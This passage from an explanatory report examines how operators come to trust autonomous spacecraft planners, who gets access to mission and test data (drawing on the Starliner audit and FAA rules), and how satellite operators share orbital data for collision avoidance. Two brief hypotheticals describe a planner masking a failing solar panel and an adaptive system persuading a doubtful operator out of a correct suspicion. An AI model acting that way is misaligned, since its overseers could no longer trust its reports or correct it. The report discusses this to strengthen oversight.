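In another experiment, which Bhaskara describes, Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested changes of route. One display gave only the suggestion. Another added the reason, such as dense fog, and a third also gave the time of the report about the fog. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the reason, but adding the time cancelled the benefit. Trust ratings showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, with the lowest for the display that added only the reason and the highest for the one that also gave the time. A team that chose a display by trust ratings might well have picked one that led operators to accept more wrong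 suggestions.

Wright and colleagues thought that showing the time of the report created ambiguity, because participants could see how old the report was but not whether its age mattered. Spacecraft displays still need to show the time, since readings may be hours old when they arrive. A better display would also estimate the effect of the delay, for instance by adding that the battery has probably lost another 6% since the reading.

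More information can also take more time to use. In a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasons, and they used more fuel when it included both reasons and predictions than when it included reasons alone. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a worse result from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which greater transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and become worse at telling it from the right advice.

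### Confidence labels and false alarms

The 2024 experiment tested whether short confidence labels are a good way to direct an operator's attention. About half the participants were told whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, meaning it was right 90% or 60% of the time. The labels had no overall benefit. Participants paid attention to them, and when the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. They also took longer and reported a higher workload.

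A "somewhat confident" label is hard to use because 60 out of 100 recommendations with that label are right. Someone who rejects them all will make 40 good decisions instead of the 60 they would make by accepting them all. The label helps only people who look more closely when they see it and can then tell which recommendations are wrong. The fuller display did not help participants do this.

An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter had better results. Airline pilots used a system that gave advice about ice on the aircraft, and those who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always disagreeing with it. How operators should respond to a confidence label therefore depends on how often the planner is right at that level of confidence.

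Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it doesn't. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly. An operator can be low on one and high on the other. In the constellation example in the previous section, two thirds of the alarms were false, so a tired operator might start ignoring them yet still assume that a silent satellite is healthy. A single trust score would not show this combination. Chen and colleagues regard frequent false alarms as the most likely reason for people to stop using automation that could help them.

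Graded alarms may reduce the problem. Wiczorek and Manzey compared alarms with two levels, "OK" and "too high", to alarms that added a middle level, "potentially too high". People did better with the middle level, at least when they were also doing another task. Participants in the 2024 experiment had only one task, which may be why its confidence labels helped less. Flight controllers usually have several tasks, so the graded alarm results may apply better to them.

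### Students, professionals and flight controllers

A student in these experiments works alone for a couple of hours, sees a wrong recommendation at least every few minutes, and may learn the right answer after each mission. A flight controller works in a team with written procedures and may go for months without seeing the automation make a serious error. On a distant mission, the team may never find out whether a skipped observation would have worked.

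These differences could affect the results in either direction. Controllers know their spacecraft well, so they may notice a wrong reason that a student would miss. But Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. People also tend to miss rare faults more than frequent ones. Experiments with students may therefore underestimate how easily professionals accept a wrong decision from a system that has worked well for years.

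Some researchers have tested transparency with professionals in other industries. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The dissertation based on this research, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' understanding of the situation and their performance, but not their mental workload. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports on three studies of licensed crews in full nuclear power plant simulators. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* concludes that tests with experts have generally supported transparency.

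Nuclear plant crews are probably the closest match to mission controllers, since they also work in teams, follow procedures and monitor equipment they can't see directly. But they receive current data and can usually act immediately, so results from their simulators apply better to a satellite in continuous contact than to a probe at Neptune.

Studies of space operators are harder to run because there are few people to recruit. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, by Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, is about the automated control of sensors that track objects in space. It lists the shortage of experts as one reason it is hard to design systems that can earn operators' trust. JPL's exercise with six operators had the same limitation.

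### Research on trust in spaceflight

*AIAA ASCEND 2022 Trust Usability Experimental Results* (2022), from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes calibrated trust as essential to safety because astronauts depend on automation and will use more of it on future missions. Later research has focused more on how to measure trust during a mission than on testing which displays lead to correct decisions.

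The only direct claim about operators of a self-planning spacecraft comes from JPL. Vaquero, Chien and colleagues (2022) report in *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* that their planning tools for the imaginary Neptune mission "helped users gain trust in the autonomy capabilities". They don't report how often users were right to accept or reject the planner's choices. Gaining trust is an improvement only if users trusted the planner too little before. If the planner were masking a failing solar panel, as in the earlier example, they would need to trust it less.

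The University of Colorado Boulder has a large programme on trust in space systems. Allison Anderson, an aerospace engineer there, says that people who supervise a satellite aren't there to see the context and can't always get data in real time, according to the university. Her group wants to predict trust as it changes, and the US Air Force is particularly interested in the work. *Trust in an Autonomous Guidance System and Resulting Behavior* (Voros, McGinley and colleagues, 2023) covers trust in a system that guides a planetary rover and what people did as a result. Behaviour is more useful for oversight than trust, because a wrong decision by the rover matters only if somebody lets it go ahead.

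Filling in a questionnaire every few minutes would interrupt astronauts' work, so the Colorado researchers are looking for less obtrusive measures. Buchner (2022), in *Multimodal Feature Selection to Unobtrusively Model Trust, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, developed models for settings such as deep-space missions. Kintz (2023) also covers workload and situation awareness, since operators may stop paying attention when they have too little to do and make mistakes when they have too much. More recently, *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), by researchers in Colorado and at the University of California, Davis, estimates trust from the body's signals and measures built into the task.

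*Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Huertas, 2025) describes proposals for autonomous systems that estimate the operator's state of mind and adapt their own behaviour to help. For example, a system might show more detail to an operator who is relying on it too much.

Even with a perfect estimate of its operator's trust, such a system would also need to estimate its own reliability at that moment, which is hardest when something unexpected has gone wrong. Suppose a planner is relying on a faulty battery sensor and detects that its operator has become doubtful. If it responds with a more persuasive explanation, the operator may dismiss a correct suspicion. Designers could avoid this by letting the system offer more evidence when trust is low, such as the raw sensor readings, without expressing more confidence in its recommendation.

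*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) tried a simpler measure in a simulated robot task inspired by future space habitats. People could rate their trust in the robot whenever they chose, and the timing of their ratings helped show what had changed their trust. The robot's reliability affected its performance, and people adjusted their trust as its performance changed. Adjusting trust this way is sensible up to a point, but an unreliable robot can perform well by chance, and a few visible results are weak evidence of how it will behave in new conditions.

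### What helps over months

During an operation, the most useful information is usually the reason for a decision, the uncertainty and the age of the data. Trust also develops over months, and no single display can show how a system has behaved over that time. New controllers often have no direct experience of a spacecraft's planner, and Lee and See explain that people in this position base their initial trust on reputation and gossip. A shared record of past performance would be a better basis for that trust.

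An overall success rate is not enough. Suppose a team has checked 200 decisions by an onboard system and found 190 of them right, or 95% (illustrative figures):

| Type of decision | Decisions | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the battery | 120 | 1 | 99% |
| Rescheduling after a fault | 60 | 1 | 98% |
| Detecting plumes | 20 | 8 | 60% |

An operator who knew only the 95% figure would trust the plume detector far too much and the battery management slightly too little. The table helps the operator set a separate level of trust for each function, which gives that trust more of what Lee and See call functional specificity. The record should also include the software version and the conditions, because results from before an update or from brighter parts of Triton may no longer apply.

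The way a team builds the record can distort it. If engineers check only the decisions that look strange, they will miss wrong decisions that look normal, so they should also check a random sample. The record also lacks outcomes for proposals that operators rejected, because the spacecraft never carried them out. The team can test some of these in simulation, but the results will be only as accurate as the model.

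The record should include near misses because a successful outcome can hide a fault. A table of results would list Remote Agent's second run as a success, so a separate entry should warn that the deadlock could still occur. Even after 30 landings without a failure, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

Known limits should be documented too, preferably next to the decisions they affect, so that nobody leaves a known error uncorrected, as DART's project did. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* calls for better documentation and discussion of anomalies in space operations, and for more communication between developers, operators and end users, who may each know about different limits.

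There is little experimental evidence on how such a record affects people over months. The closest comes from a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Before each block of missions, participants learned how reliable the automation was. A fuller display helped them reject more wrong advice when they knew that reliability was lower, but not when they knew it was high, perhaps because they then saw less need to check.

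A good record could therefore make operators less careful. Lee and See describe a field study by Zuboff that supports this. As workers learned to use new technology, they based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding, and finally on faith. To keep operators checking, a mission team could plant realistic faults in its regular training simulations and tell each operator afterwards how many of the autonomy's wrong decisions they caught and how many of its right ones they rejected.

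## Who should have access to the data?

Training results help only the people who can see them and who look at them. Before Starliner carried two astronauts in 2024, NASA had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's data on failures during flight-simulator training, but it did not use that right. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reports this finding in its summary of a June 2026 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General.

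### What each party needs

Suppose that onboard software switches off two thrusters while a spacecraft approaches a space station. Many people have a reasonable claim to know about it, but they need different things at different times:

| Party | What it needs | How soon | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Live telemetry, the decision trace and the log of commands | Seconds to minutes | As much as the link can carry |
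| Crew | Which thrusters are off, why, and how to restore them | At once | A short summary, with the readings behind it on request |
| Manufacturer | Pressure and temperature curves, software versions, and records from similar flights | Hours, or minutes if the operator needs advice | Full detail for its own equipment |
| Customer agency | The operator's records, plus test and simulator results | Before it approves the flight, then live | Full detail on anything that affects the crew or the mission |
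| Regulator | Evidence about danger to the public and compliance with the licence | Hours to days after a mishap | A summary, with the right to inspect the rest |
| Accident investigator | An unaltered copy of all the records, including those on design and testing | Preservation at once, access within days | Full detail |
| Researchers | Many decisions and their outcomes, including ordinary ones | Months | Enough to test a method |
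| Public | What happened, why, and what will change | A first account in days, a report within about a year | A plain account and the main evidence |

One company may fill several of these roles, as Boeing does on Starliner. When the roles are separate, a manufacturer with data from all its customers can notice patterns that they miss individually, such as the same type of valve sticking once on each of five satellites with different owners. An owner may still withhold its data, for example if it expects a warranty dispute.

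Crew members accept the risk of the flight, so they have a strong claim to any test results that bear on their survival. They also have a claim to privacy. Cabin audio and the physiological measures of trust and workload described earlier could help investigators, but astronauts will try to avoid these sensors if managers can use the readings to choose the next crew.

Autonomy adds another party, the developer of the decision-making software. An investigator may need to rerun a neural network to test an explanation of its choices, but the network may be its developer's most valuable secret. One compromise is for the investigator to supply the inputs and watch the developer run the test on its own premises. A hash of the network taken before the flight would show whether the developer was testing the version that flew.

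### Insight under a fixed-price contract

NASA owned the space shuttle, so it could direct the work and see the results. Under the Commercial Crew Program, which replaced the shuttle for trips to the space station, the companies own the spacecraft. In 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX.

NASA distinguishes "insight", its right to see a contractor's data and work, from "oversight", its authority to direct that work. It still had powerful authority over Starliner because it could refuse to certify the spacecraft or put a crew on it, but its hands-off approach had limited the knowledge it needed to use that authority well. Isaacman said that NASA had not applied the distinction between insight and oversight consistently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

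A fixed price gives the company a reason to limit the tests and data it offers. Boeing has absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs on Starliner, SpacePolicyOnline reports. If NASA asks for another test, or for data in a new format, the company either pays for the work or asks NASA to change the contract. NASA's managers then have to justify the added cost and delay, so they also have a reason not to ask.

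NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticized this model in its report for 2025. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel thought NASA had applied fixed-price contracts too early, to spacecraft still in development. This blurred the roles of NASA and industry and reduced the agency's ability to maintain technical oversight.

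The case for the model is mainly financial. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building Moon landers on similar terms, and a March 2026 audit found that the approach had controlled contract costs effectively. SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*. But the audit also found gaps in the oversight of crew safety.

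SpaceX's Crew Dragon had the same type of contract as Starliner, so the contract type cannot fully explain Starliner's troubles. NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020, and it had flown 12 crewed missions to the station by the end of September 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). NASA may not have scrutinised the two companies equally. The June audit found that NASA was initially overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and used components that had flown before. In 2020, Steve Stich, the programme's manager, suggested that NASA had naturally paid more attention to SpaceX's newer methods. NASA's formal right to insight was therefore probably less useful at Boeing, where it expected fewer problems.

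### The Inspector General's findings on Starliner

The audit covers the whole programme, not just access to data. It found that NASA had accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules, which led to shortfalls in hardware, software, propulsion and simulator testing. It also found that unclear rules contributed to NASA's long delay in declaring the crewed flight a mishap.

The auditors describe two problems with NASA's access to simulator data. NASA's rights to the data were limited, which a better contract could fix. NASA also did not use the rights it had, so it never fully analysed the simulation failures, and broader rights alone would not have changed that.

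Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, reports that the data would probably have helped with crew safety before the launch. How much they would have helped is hard to judge. A simulator contains only the physics its programmers know about, so it probably could not have revealed that heat made the seals in Starliner's thrusters swell. It could have shown how the crew and the software would handle the failure of several thrusters, the situation Butch Wilmore faced on the way to the station.

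The auditors made six recommendations:

- Delay payments to Boeing until NASA has certified Starliner.
- Agree a schedule with Boeing for the next flights.
- Document and resolve all the problems from the crewed flight in NASA's mishap information system.
- Give NASA access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes.
- Clarify the rules for classifying mishaps.
- Give priority to hiring people with critical skills.

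NASA agreed to all of the recommendations, according to Howell. The one on hiring may matter as much for access to data as the one on simulator tests, because the auditors warned that staff shortages could further weaken oversight. The one on payments could also help, because a customer that pays early gives up some of its power to insist on data. The auditors questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing for flights that might never happen.

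NASA's agreement does not guarantee that any of this will happen. In its *Semiannual Report*, NASA OIG counted 101 recommendations that the agency had not yet carried out.

Boeing's public comments have been more general, and the two cited here do not address the simulator data. After NASA published its own investigation in February, the company said that it was grateful for the inquiry and was working closely with NASA to prepare for future flights (Byrne, 2026). Around the time of the audit, its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told an interviewer that he was confident Starliner would overcome its problems (*NASA IG cites overconfidence and unrealistic schedules for Starliner woes*, 2026).

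Access can also fail inside the customer agency. According to Scientific American, people outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded during the crewed flight and raised concerns about data transparency. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* (Wattles, 2026) reports that Isaacman called NASA's initial decision to let the programme investigate itself "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". A right of access granted to NASA may in practice belong to a few managers who have a stake in the launch.

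Isaacman now wants NASA to move from insight towards hands-on oversight. As part of this, the agency is converting contractor positions back to civil service jobs to rebuild its engineering skills, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. More oversight would give NASA's engineers the access and expertise to notice suspicious data. It would also cost more, and it could make NASA partly responsible for design choices it would later have to judge.

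### Legal duties after a mishap

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries under a set of rules called Part 450. If something goes wrong, the operator must:

- notify the FAA immediately if someone has died or suffered a serious injury, and otherwise within 24 hours;
- preserve the data and physical evidence;
- send a preliminary written report within five days;
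- investigate the root causes, report the results, and normally take preventive measures before the next flight.

Operators must keep records of their licence compliance for three years. After more serious mishaps, they must keep all related records until any federal investigation has ended and the FAA says they can stop. Federal officials may inspect and copy the records. Even after a normal flight, an operator must check whether the data agree with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any differences before it flies again. These provisions predate August 2025, when the president ordered the Transportation Department to reconsider Part 450 with the aim of loosening it.

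The duty to preserve data covers only data that exist, so an operator whose planner never recorded the options it rejected could comply fully and still have no record of them to give an investigator.

The lead investigator depends on what happened and who owned the mission:

| Event | Who normally leads the investigation |
|---|---|
| A commercial rocket fails without hurting anyone | The operator, under FAA supervision |
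| A commercial launch or re-entry kills or seriously injures someone | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| NASA loses a crew, or a crewed spacecraft that flies under a NASA contract | An independent commission that the President appoints |
| A spacecraft under contract to NASA nearly loses its crew in orbit | NASA |
| A private satellite's planner makes a serious mistake in orbit | Usually the satellite's operator |

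The FAA and the NTSB agreed in 2022 on which of them leads an accident investigation. The NTSB's cases include those in which debris damages unrelated property and could easily have killed someone. After the Columbia accident, Congress passed a 2005 law that requires a presidential commission to investigate certain spacecraft accidents.

The last row of the table shows the largest gap for autonomous spacecraft. The FAA's authority mainly covers launch and re-entry, and other US agencies license a satellite's use of radio frequencies or its imaging of the Earth. None of these agencies has a general duty to investigate why a satellite's software made a bad decision in orbit.

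Congress has also generally barred the FAA, until January 2028, from regulating the design or operation of commercial spacecraft to protect the people on board. The agency can still act against a feature or practice that has caused a serious injury or death, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. Supporters of the limit argue that early rules would lock companies into designs before anyone knows which are safest. That argument depends on companies learning from experience, so it also supports keeping good records of near misses.

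Operators must tell paying passengers in writing what the known risks are, what the vehicle's safety record is, and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. A passenger would learn how many accidents there had been, but would not receive the telemetry.

Even where the FAA has authority, it may not get answers to its questions. When Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California in 2014, cockpit video and telemetry let the NTSB announce within days that the co-pilot had unlocked the vehicle's braking system too early. The board later found that FAA managers had filtered their engineers' technical questions before passing them to the builder, Scaled Composites. The managers were under pressure to decide on the permit quickly, and it was not always clear whether a question concerned public safety or only the success of the flight.

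Britain gives spaceflight accidents to a separate investigator. Under its 2021 regulations, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers some operators of ground infrastructure for space services. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant cyber incident, give details within 72 hours and normally send a final report a month later. An onboard planner that fails without any attack would not trigger these deadlines.

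Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, countries agree to inform the United Nations, scientists and the public about their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each government to decide how much to reveal. Spaceflight has no global equivalent of aviation's much more detailed agreement, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets out who may take part in an accident investigation and protects sensitive records such as cockpit recordings.

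### Reasons to keep data secret

A company may have spent years learning how to make a reliable thruster, and a complete set of test data could show a competitor how to copy it. If companies expect NASA to leak their data, they will share less. US law makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a trade secret without legal authority.

But secrecy can hide a danger from others who use similar parts, and a company can call information a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing. After SpaceX's first full Starship test flight, in 2023, the FAA announced that the company had to make 63 corrections. It did not release the investigation report, because the report contained proprietary and export-controlled information, so outsiders could not judge whether the corrections were the right ones.

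Export controls restrict who can see some spacecraft data, because rockets and missiles use much of the same technology. An engineer can break the rules by showing controlled design data to a foreign colleague in the same office, which is a serious problem for missions with international crews or partners. However, the State Department's arms-export rules expressly exclude telemetry from "technical data" if it is limited to a spacecraft's health, status, measurements or raw sensor output. The controls are more likely to apply to the drawings, source code and analysis that explain the telemetry.

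Whether data counts as telemetry affects how easily it can be shared. A log that shows a thruster's pressure falling would probably qualify, but a planner's source code would not. A list of the options that the planner rejected is harder to classify because it doesn't closely resemble either. Operators should ask for a ruling on such lists before launch, because lawyers might need weeks to settle the question after an accident.

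Sharing data also creates security risks because an attacker can use some of it immediately. A live feed could show that a satellite is in safe mode and has few defences, and a command dictionary could help someone forge instructions. A year-old battery reading is usually harmless, but a command format remains useful to an attacker for as long as the spacecraft uses it. Operators can reduce the danger by delaying publication and by keeping the systems that distribute telemetry separate from those that send commands.

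Openness can improve security too, because outsiders can find mistakes that the developers missed. A flaw in a NASA toolkit for ground software became public in August 2026, which gave its users a chance to protect themselves but also showed attackers where to look. The usual compromise is to tell the developer first and publish once a fix is ready.

Fear of blame may restrict records more than any of these, because it affects what people write down. A controller who expects punishment for dismissing a warning has a reason not to log it. A company that expects a lawsuit may tell its engineers to discuss a problem by phone. But families of the dead and taxpayers have a right to know who made a reckless decision, and a system that never blames anyone gives managers little reason to be careful.

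US aviation law partly separates accident investigation from lawsuits. A court cannot admit an NTSB accident report as evidence in a claim for damages, so engineers who help the board are less likely to have its conclusions used against them in court. The board also may not release a cockpit voice recording to the public. Injured people can still sue and obtain evidence in other ways.

### Tiered access and independent custody

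One way to handle competing claims is to give each party a different level of access, much as in the table at the start of this section. This works well for routine matters, but people on a lower level can't ask for a record if they don't know it exists.

An index of every test, anomaly and stored recording would help. It could give the date and subject of each, without the measurements themselves. If NASA's safety engineers had seen an index entry reading "simulator run stopped after thruster failures", they could have asked for the details. The company should not be able to remove an entry. If it refuses to provide the details, it should have to give a written reason, and whoever asked should have a right of appeal.

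It is also risky for the operator to hold the only complete copy, because the operator might delete data, lose it during a change of computer systems, or go bankrupt. An independent custodian could keep a sealed copy and open it only under agreed conditions, such as a death or a request from an investigator. Storage would be cheap. The spacecraft in the earlier data budget produces 864 MB of engineering data a day, or about 315 GB a year, which fits on a portable drive.

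Aviation has a partial precedent. The non-profit MITRE combines flight data from many US airlines for a safety programme, under agreements that limit its use. The airlines can compare themselves with the whole industry without seeing one another's records.

Spacecraft records would be harder to protect, because so few companies fly people that removing their names would hide little. A reader who saw that a capsule had lost five thrusters near the space station would know which capsule it was. A central archive would also attract spies, so its data should be encrypted, with the key split between the operator and another party.

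Neither arrangement would have been enough for Starliner. A custodian could have preserved the simulator results, but someone at NASA would still have had to read them.

### Contract clauses before the flight

The audit points towards a simple change, which is to make delivery automatic. If NASA has to request data, a busy manager can put off the request until after the launch. A contract could instead require the company to:

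- deliver flight, test and simulator data within a fixed number of days;
- include the calibration tables, channel dictionaries and software versions that engineers need to interpret them;
- keep a working copy of the onboard planner for as long as it keeps the mission's records;
- let safety engineers outside the programme see the same data as the programme's managers;
- transfer these duties to any new owner.

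The best time to negotiate data access is while several companies are competing for the contract, because the customer may have little choice later. For example, NASA needs to buy more flights to keep the space station fully crewed until 2030, and it can buy them only from Boeing or SpaceX. One flight with four seats costs more than $300 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing Starliner costly but cheaper for NASA than SpaceX switch, audit says* (2026).

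Companies could reasonably object that NASA has too few people to read all the data. Automatic delivery should therefore include a short list of failed tests and unexplained results, and NASA should check a random sample of the rest. NASA could also link some payments to certain records, so that someone would notice a missing file when it held up an invoice.

### Redacted publication

NASA says it worked with Boeing on the redactions in the Starliner report to protect proprietary and private material. Publishing the rest was much better than publishing nothing, because the report's criticism of NASA's managers remained readable and allowed Congress and journalists to ask better questions. But many of the technical details about the thrusters and helium leaks are missing.

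It makes sense to consult the company about redactions, because it knows best what its competitors could use, but it should not have the final say, because it also benefits from hiding its mistakes. An independent engineer with access to the full report could check whether each redaction protects a real secret and whether the published evidence still supports the conclusions.

A company can often explain a failure without giving away its designs. After a Crew Dragon capsule exploded in a ground test in April 2019, SpaceX published a likely cause within three months. Oxidizer had leaked into a helium line, and when the system was pressurized, the liquid struck a titanium valve and started a fire. Other engineers could use that explanation to check their own spacecraft for the same danger.

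### Protected safety reporting

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the FAA and removes names from the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

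Reports like these could explain what telemetry can't. A log might show that a controller acknowledged an alarm in two seconds, but the controller could add that the alarm had sounded 40 times that night and everyone had stopped reading it. For autonomous spacecraft, the most valuable reports might come from operators who nearly approved a bad plan and noticed the problem by luck, because the flight data would show only that the plan was rejected.

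NASA is a good host for aviation's confidential reporting system partly because it does not regulate or employ airline pilots. It could not be as neutral about spacecraft. A Boeing engineer who reported a problem with Starliner would be writing to the company's customer, and the team is so small that colleagues might guess who wrote the report even if it carried no name. NASA has had a confidential channel for its own staff and contractors since 1987, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, but an outside body would be safer for reports about companies that want NASA's business.

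Protecting people from punishment would solve only part of the problem. The person who told Starliner's investigators that they had stopped speaking up expected managers to be dismissive, and a confidential form wouldn't change that. The body that receives the reports should therefore have the power to demand a written answer from the programme and to tell the safety panel if none arrives.

Airlines that join an approved FAA programme collect detailed recordings from routine flights, and the FAA does not use these to punish the airline or its crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A regulator could make a similar promise to satellite operators who share decision traces from ordinary operations and near misses. The regulator would still need the power to order repairs. Otherwise, an operator could submit evidence that its planning software is dangerous and then keep using it.

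## What do spacecraft operators share with one another?

Avoiding collisions that can destroy their satellites is a more urgent reason for operators to share data than learning from one another's mistakes. Two satellites whose paths cross in low Earth orbit may meet at more than 10 kilometres per second, so each operator needs to know hours or days ahead where the other's satellite will be.

The basic record operators share is an ephemeris, a table of a spacecraft's predicted positions and velocities over time. A good one includes planned engine burns and an estimate of how far off each position might be. Screening software compares the ephemerides of thousands of objects to find conjunctions, or close approaches between two of them. It sends the operators a conjunction data message with the time, predicted miss distance and uncertainty.

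The operator, or the satellite's own software, uses the message to work out the chance of a collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, a good approximation is:

P ≈ R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance, σ is the combined uncertainty of the two positions (as a standard deviation), and R is how close the centres of the satellites must come for them to touch. For a predicted miss of 200 metres and an R of 10 metres (illustrative figures), the uncertainty makes an enormous difference:

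| Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| 30 metres | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 100 metres | About 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,000 metres | About 1 in 20,000 |

The risk in the last row is lower than in the middle row only because the satellites' future positions are so uncertain. An operator who claims an uncertainty of 30 metres when it is 100 metres will hide a serious danger.

SpaceX (2026), in a report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the industry's standard threshold for dodging as a collision risk of 1 in 10,000. An operator using that threshold would not dodge in the case in the last row, but SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites would, because their threshold is 3 in 10 million.

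### An unannounced burn

An ephemeris becomes wrong as soon as a satellite makes a burn that it does not include. Suppose that a satellite 550 kilometres up speeds up by just 1 centimetre per second along its orbit:

- The burn raises the orbit by an average of about 18 metres.
- A higher orbit takes longer, in this case by about 0.023 seconds on an orbit of 95 minutes.
- At 7.6 kilometres per second, the satellite falls about 170 metres further behind its old schedule on every orbit.
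- After a day, or about 15 orbits, it is 3 × 0.01 × 86,400 ≈ 2,600 metres behind.

The last line uses the general rule that, over whole orbits, the shift is three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. A satellite that brakes slightly gets ahead of schedule by the same amount.

Larger burns can create a danger within hours. On 1 October 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 kilometres from another company's satellite. About four and a half hours beforehand, the other satellite made an unannounced burn that cut the predicted distance to 57 metres, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* (2026). If the whole change was along the orbit, a burn of about 18 centimetres per second would have been enough to cause it. SpaceX detected the change within an hour and moved its satellite to widen the gap to 1 kilometre.

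In August 2026, an updated warning reached another Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before a close approach, too late for the satellite to fire its engine. Clubic's *Starlink frôle la collision* (2026) reports that the satellite turned its solar panels edge-on to present a smaller target, and the two objects passed 134 metres apart.

SpaceX is the only source for both accounts, and it published them while asking other operators to share more data. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX also counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that occurred within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. SpaceX acknowledges that not all of these were dangerous, and outsiders cannot tell how many were without knowing how it defines a close approach.

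### Starlink's automatic avoidance

Starlink's ground systems send conjunction messages to the satellites, and software on board plans and carries out the burns. From December 2025 to May 2026, the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or about 1,100 a day. If a controller needed five minutes to approve each one, the work would take 95 hours a day. Instead, people oversee this kind of autonomy by setting the threshold for manoeuvring in advance and reviewing the results.

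The workload also seems to be growing. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports a total of more than 355,000 manoeuvres for the past year. If that year ended in May, the satellites made about 40% more manoeuvres in the second half than in the first. One Chinese satellite accounted for 1,809 manoeuvres in the six months to May, about ten a day.

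SpaceX's *Stargaze* argues that the October 2025 encounter might have ended badly if the response had required human approval. That is plausible, although people with four hours' notice could have approved one urgent burn. The number of burns is the stronger argument for automation, because a controller who approves hundreds a day will probably stop checking each one carefully.

Automatic dodging causes a new problem when both satellites can do it. Suppose that satellite A is due to pass 200 metres below satellite B, and each satellite's software assumes that the other will stay on its path (illustrative figures):

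1. A's software prefers to climb, because the thin upper atmosphere is slowly dragging the satellite down anyway. It plans to rise by 600 metres and pass 400 metres above B.
2. B's software plans to rise by 400 metres, which would widen the gap from 200 metres to 600.
3. Both satellites carry out their plans, arrive at the same height and collide.

Two satellites that both move to avoid each other can still collide, even if either manoeuvre alone would have been safe. The simplest solution is to agree in advance which satellite moves. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, and NASA does not move its own unless SpaceX tells it otherwise. The exception is needed because a Starlink satellite with a broken engine can't move.

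SpaceX uses a different arrangement, "time-domain deconfliction", when another operator's satellite passes through the altitudes where Starlink operates. The other operator is responsible for moving while the close approach is far off, and SpaceX takes over responsibility when it is near. If the first burn fails or is too small, the Starlink satellite still has time to move. The two operators don't need to talk during each encounter, but they need a clear handover time and an up-to-date record of any burn made before the handover.

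These arrangements are also lopsided. SpaceX reports that, outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months. One company can make most of the avoidance maneuvers while its satellites outnumber everyone else's, but two very large constellations with similar software would need a rule for which satellite moves.

Each avoidance manoeuvre also makes the satellite's previous ephemeris wrong. Space-Track, the US military's website for exchanging orbital data, screens for close approaches every eight hours, and in that time a burn of 1 centimetre per second shifts a satellite by about 860 metres. An onboard planner that can change the satellite's orbit should therefore send its plan to the ground before a burn, or stay within a range of positions the operator has already published. In an emergency, the satellite may have to burn first, and it should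 then send its new ephemeris before any other data.

### Why flight paths are missing

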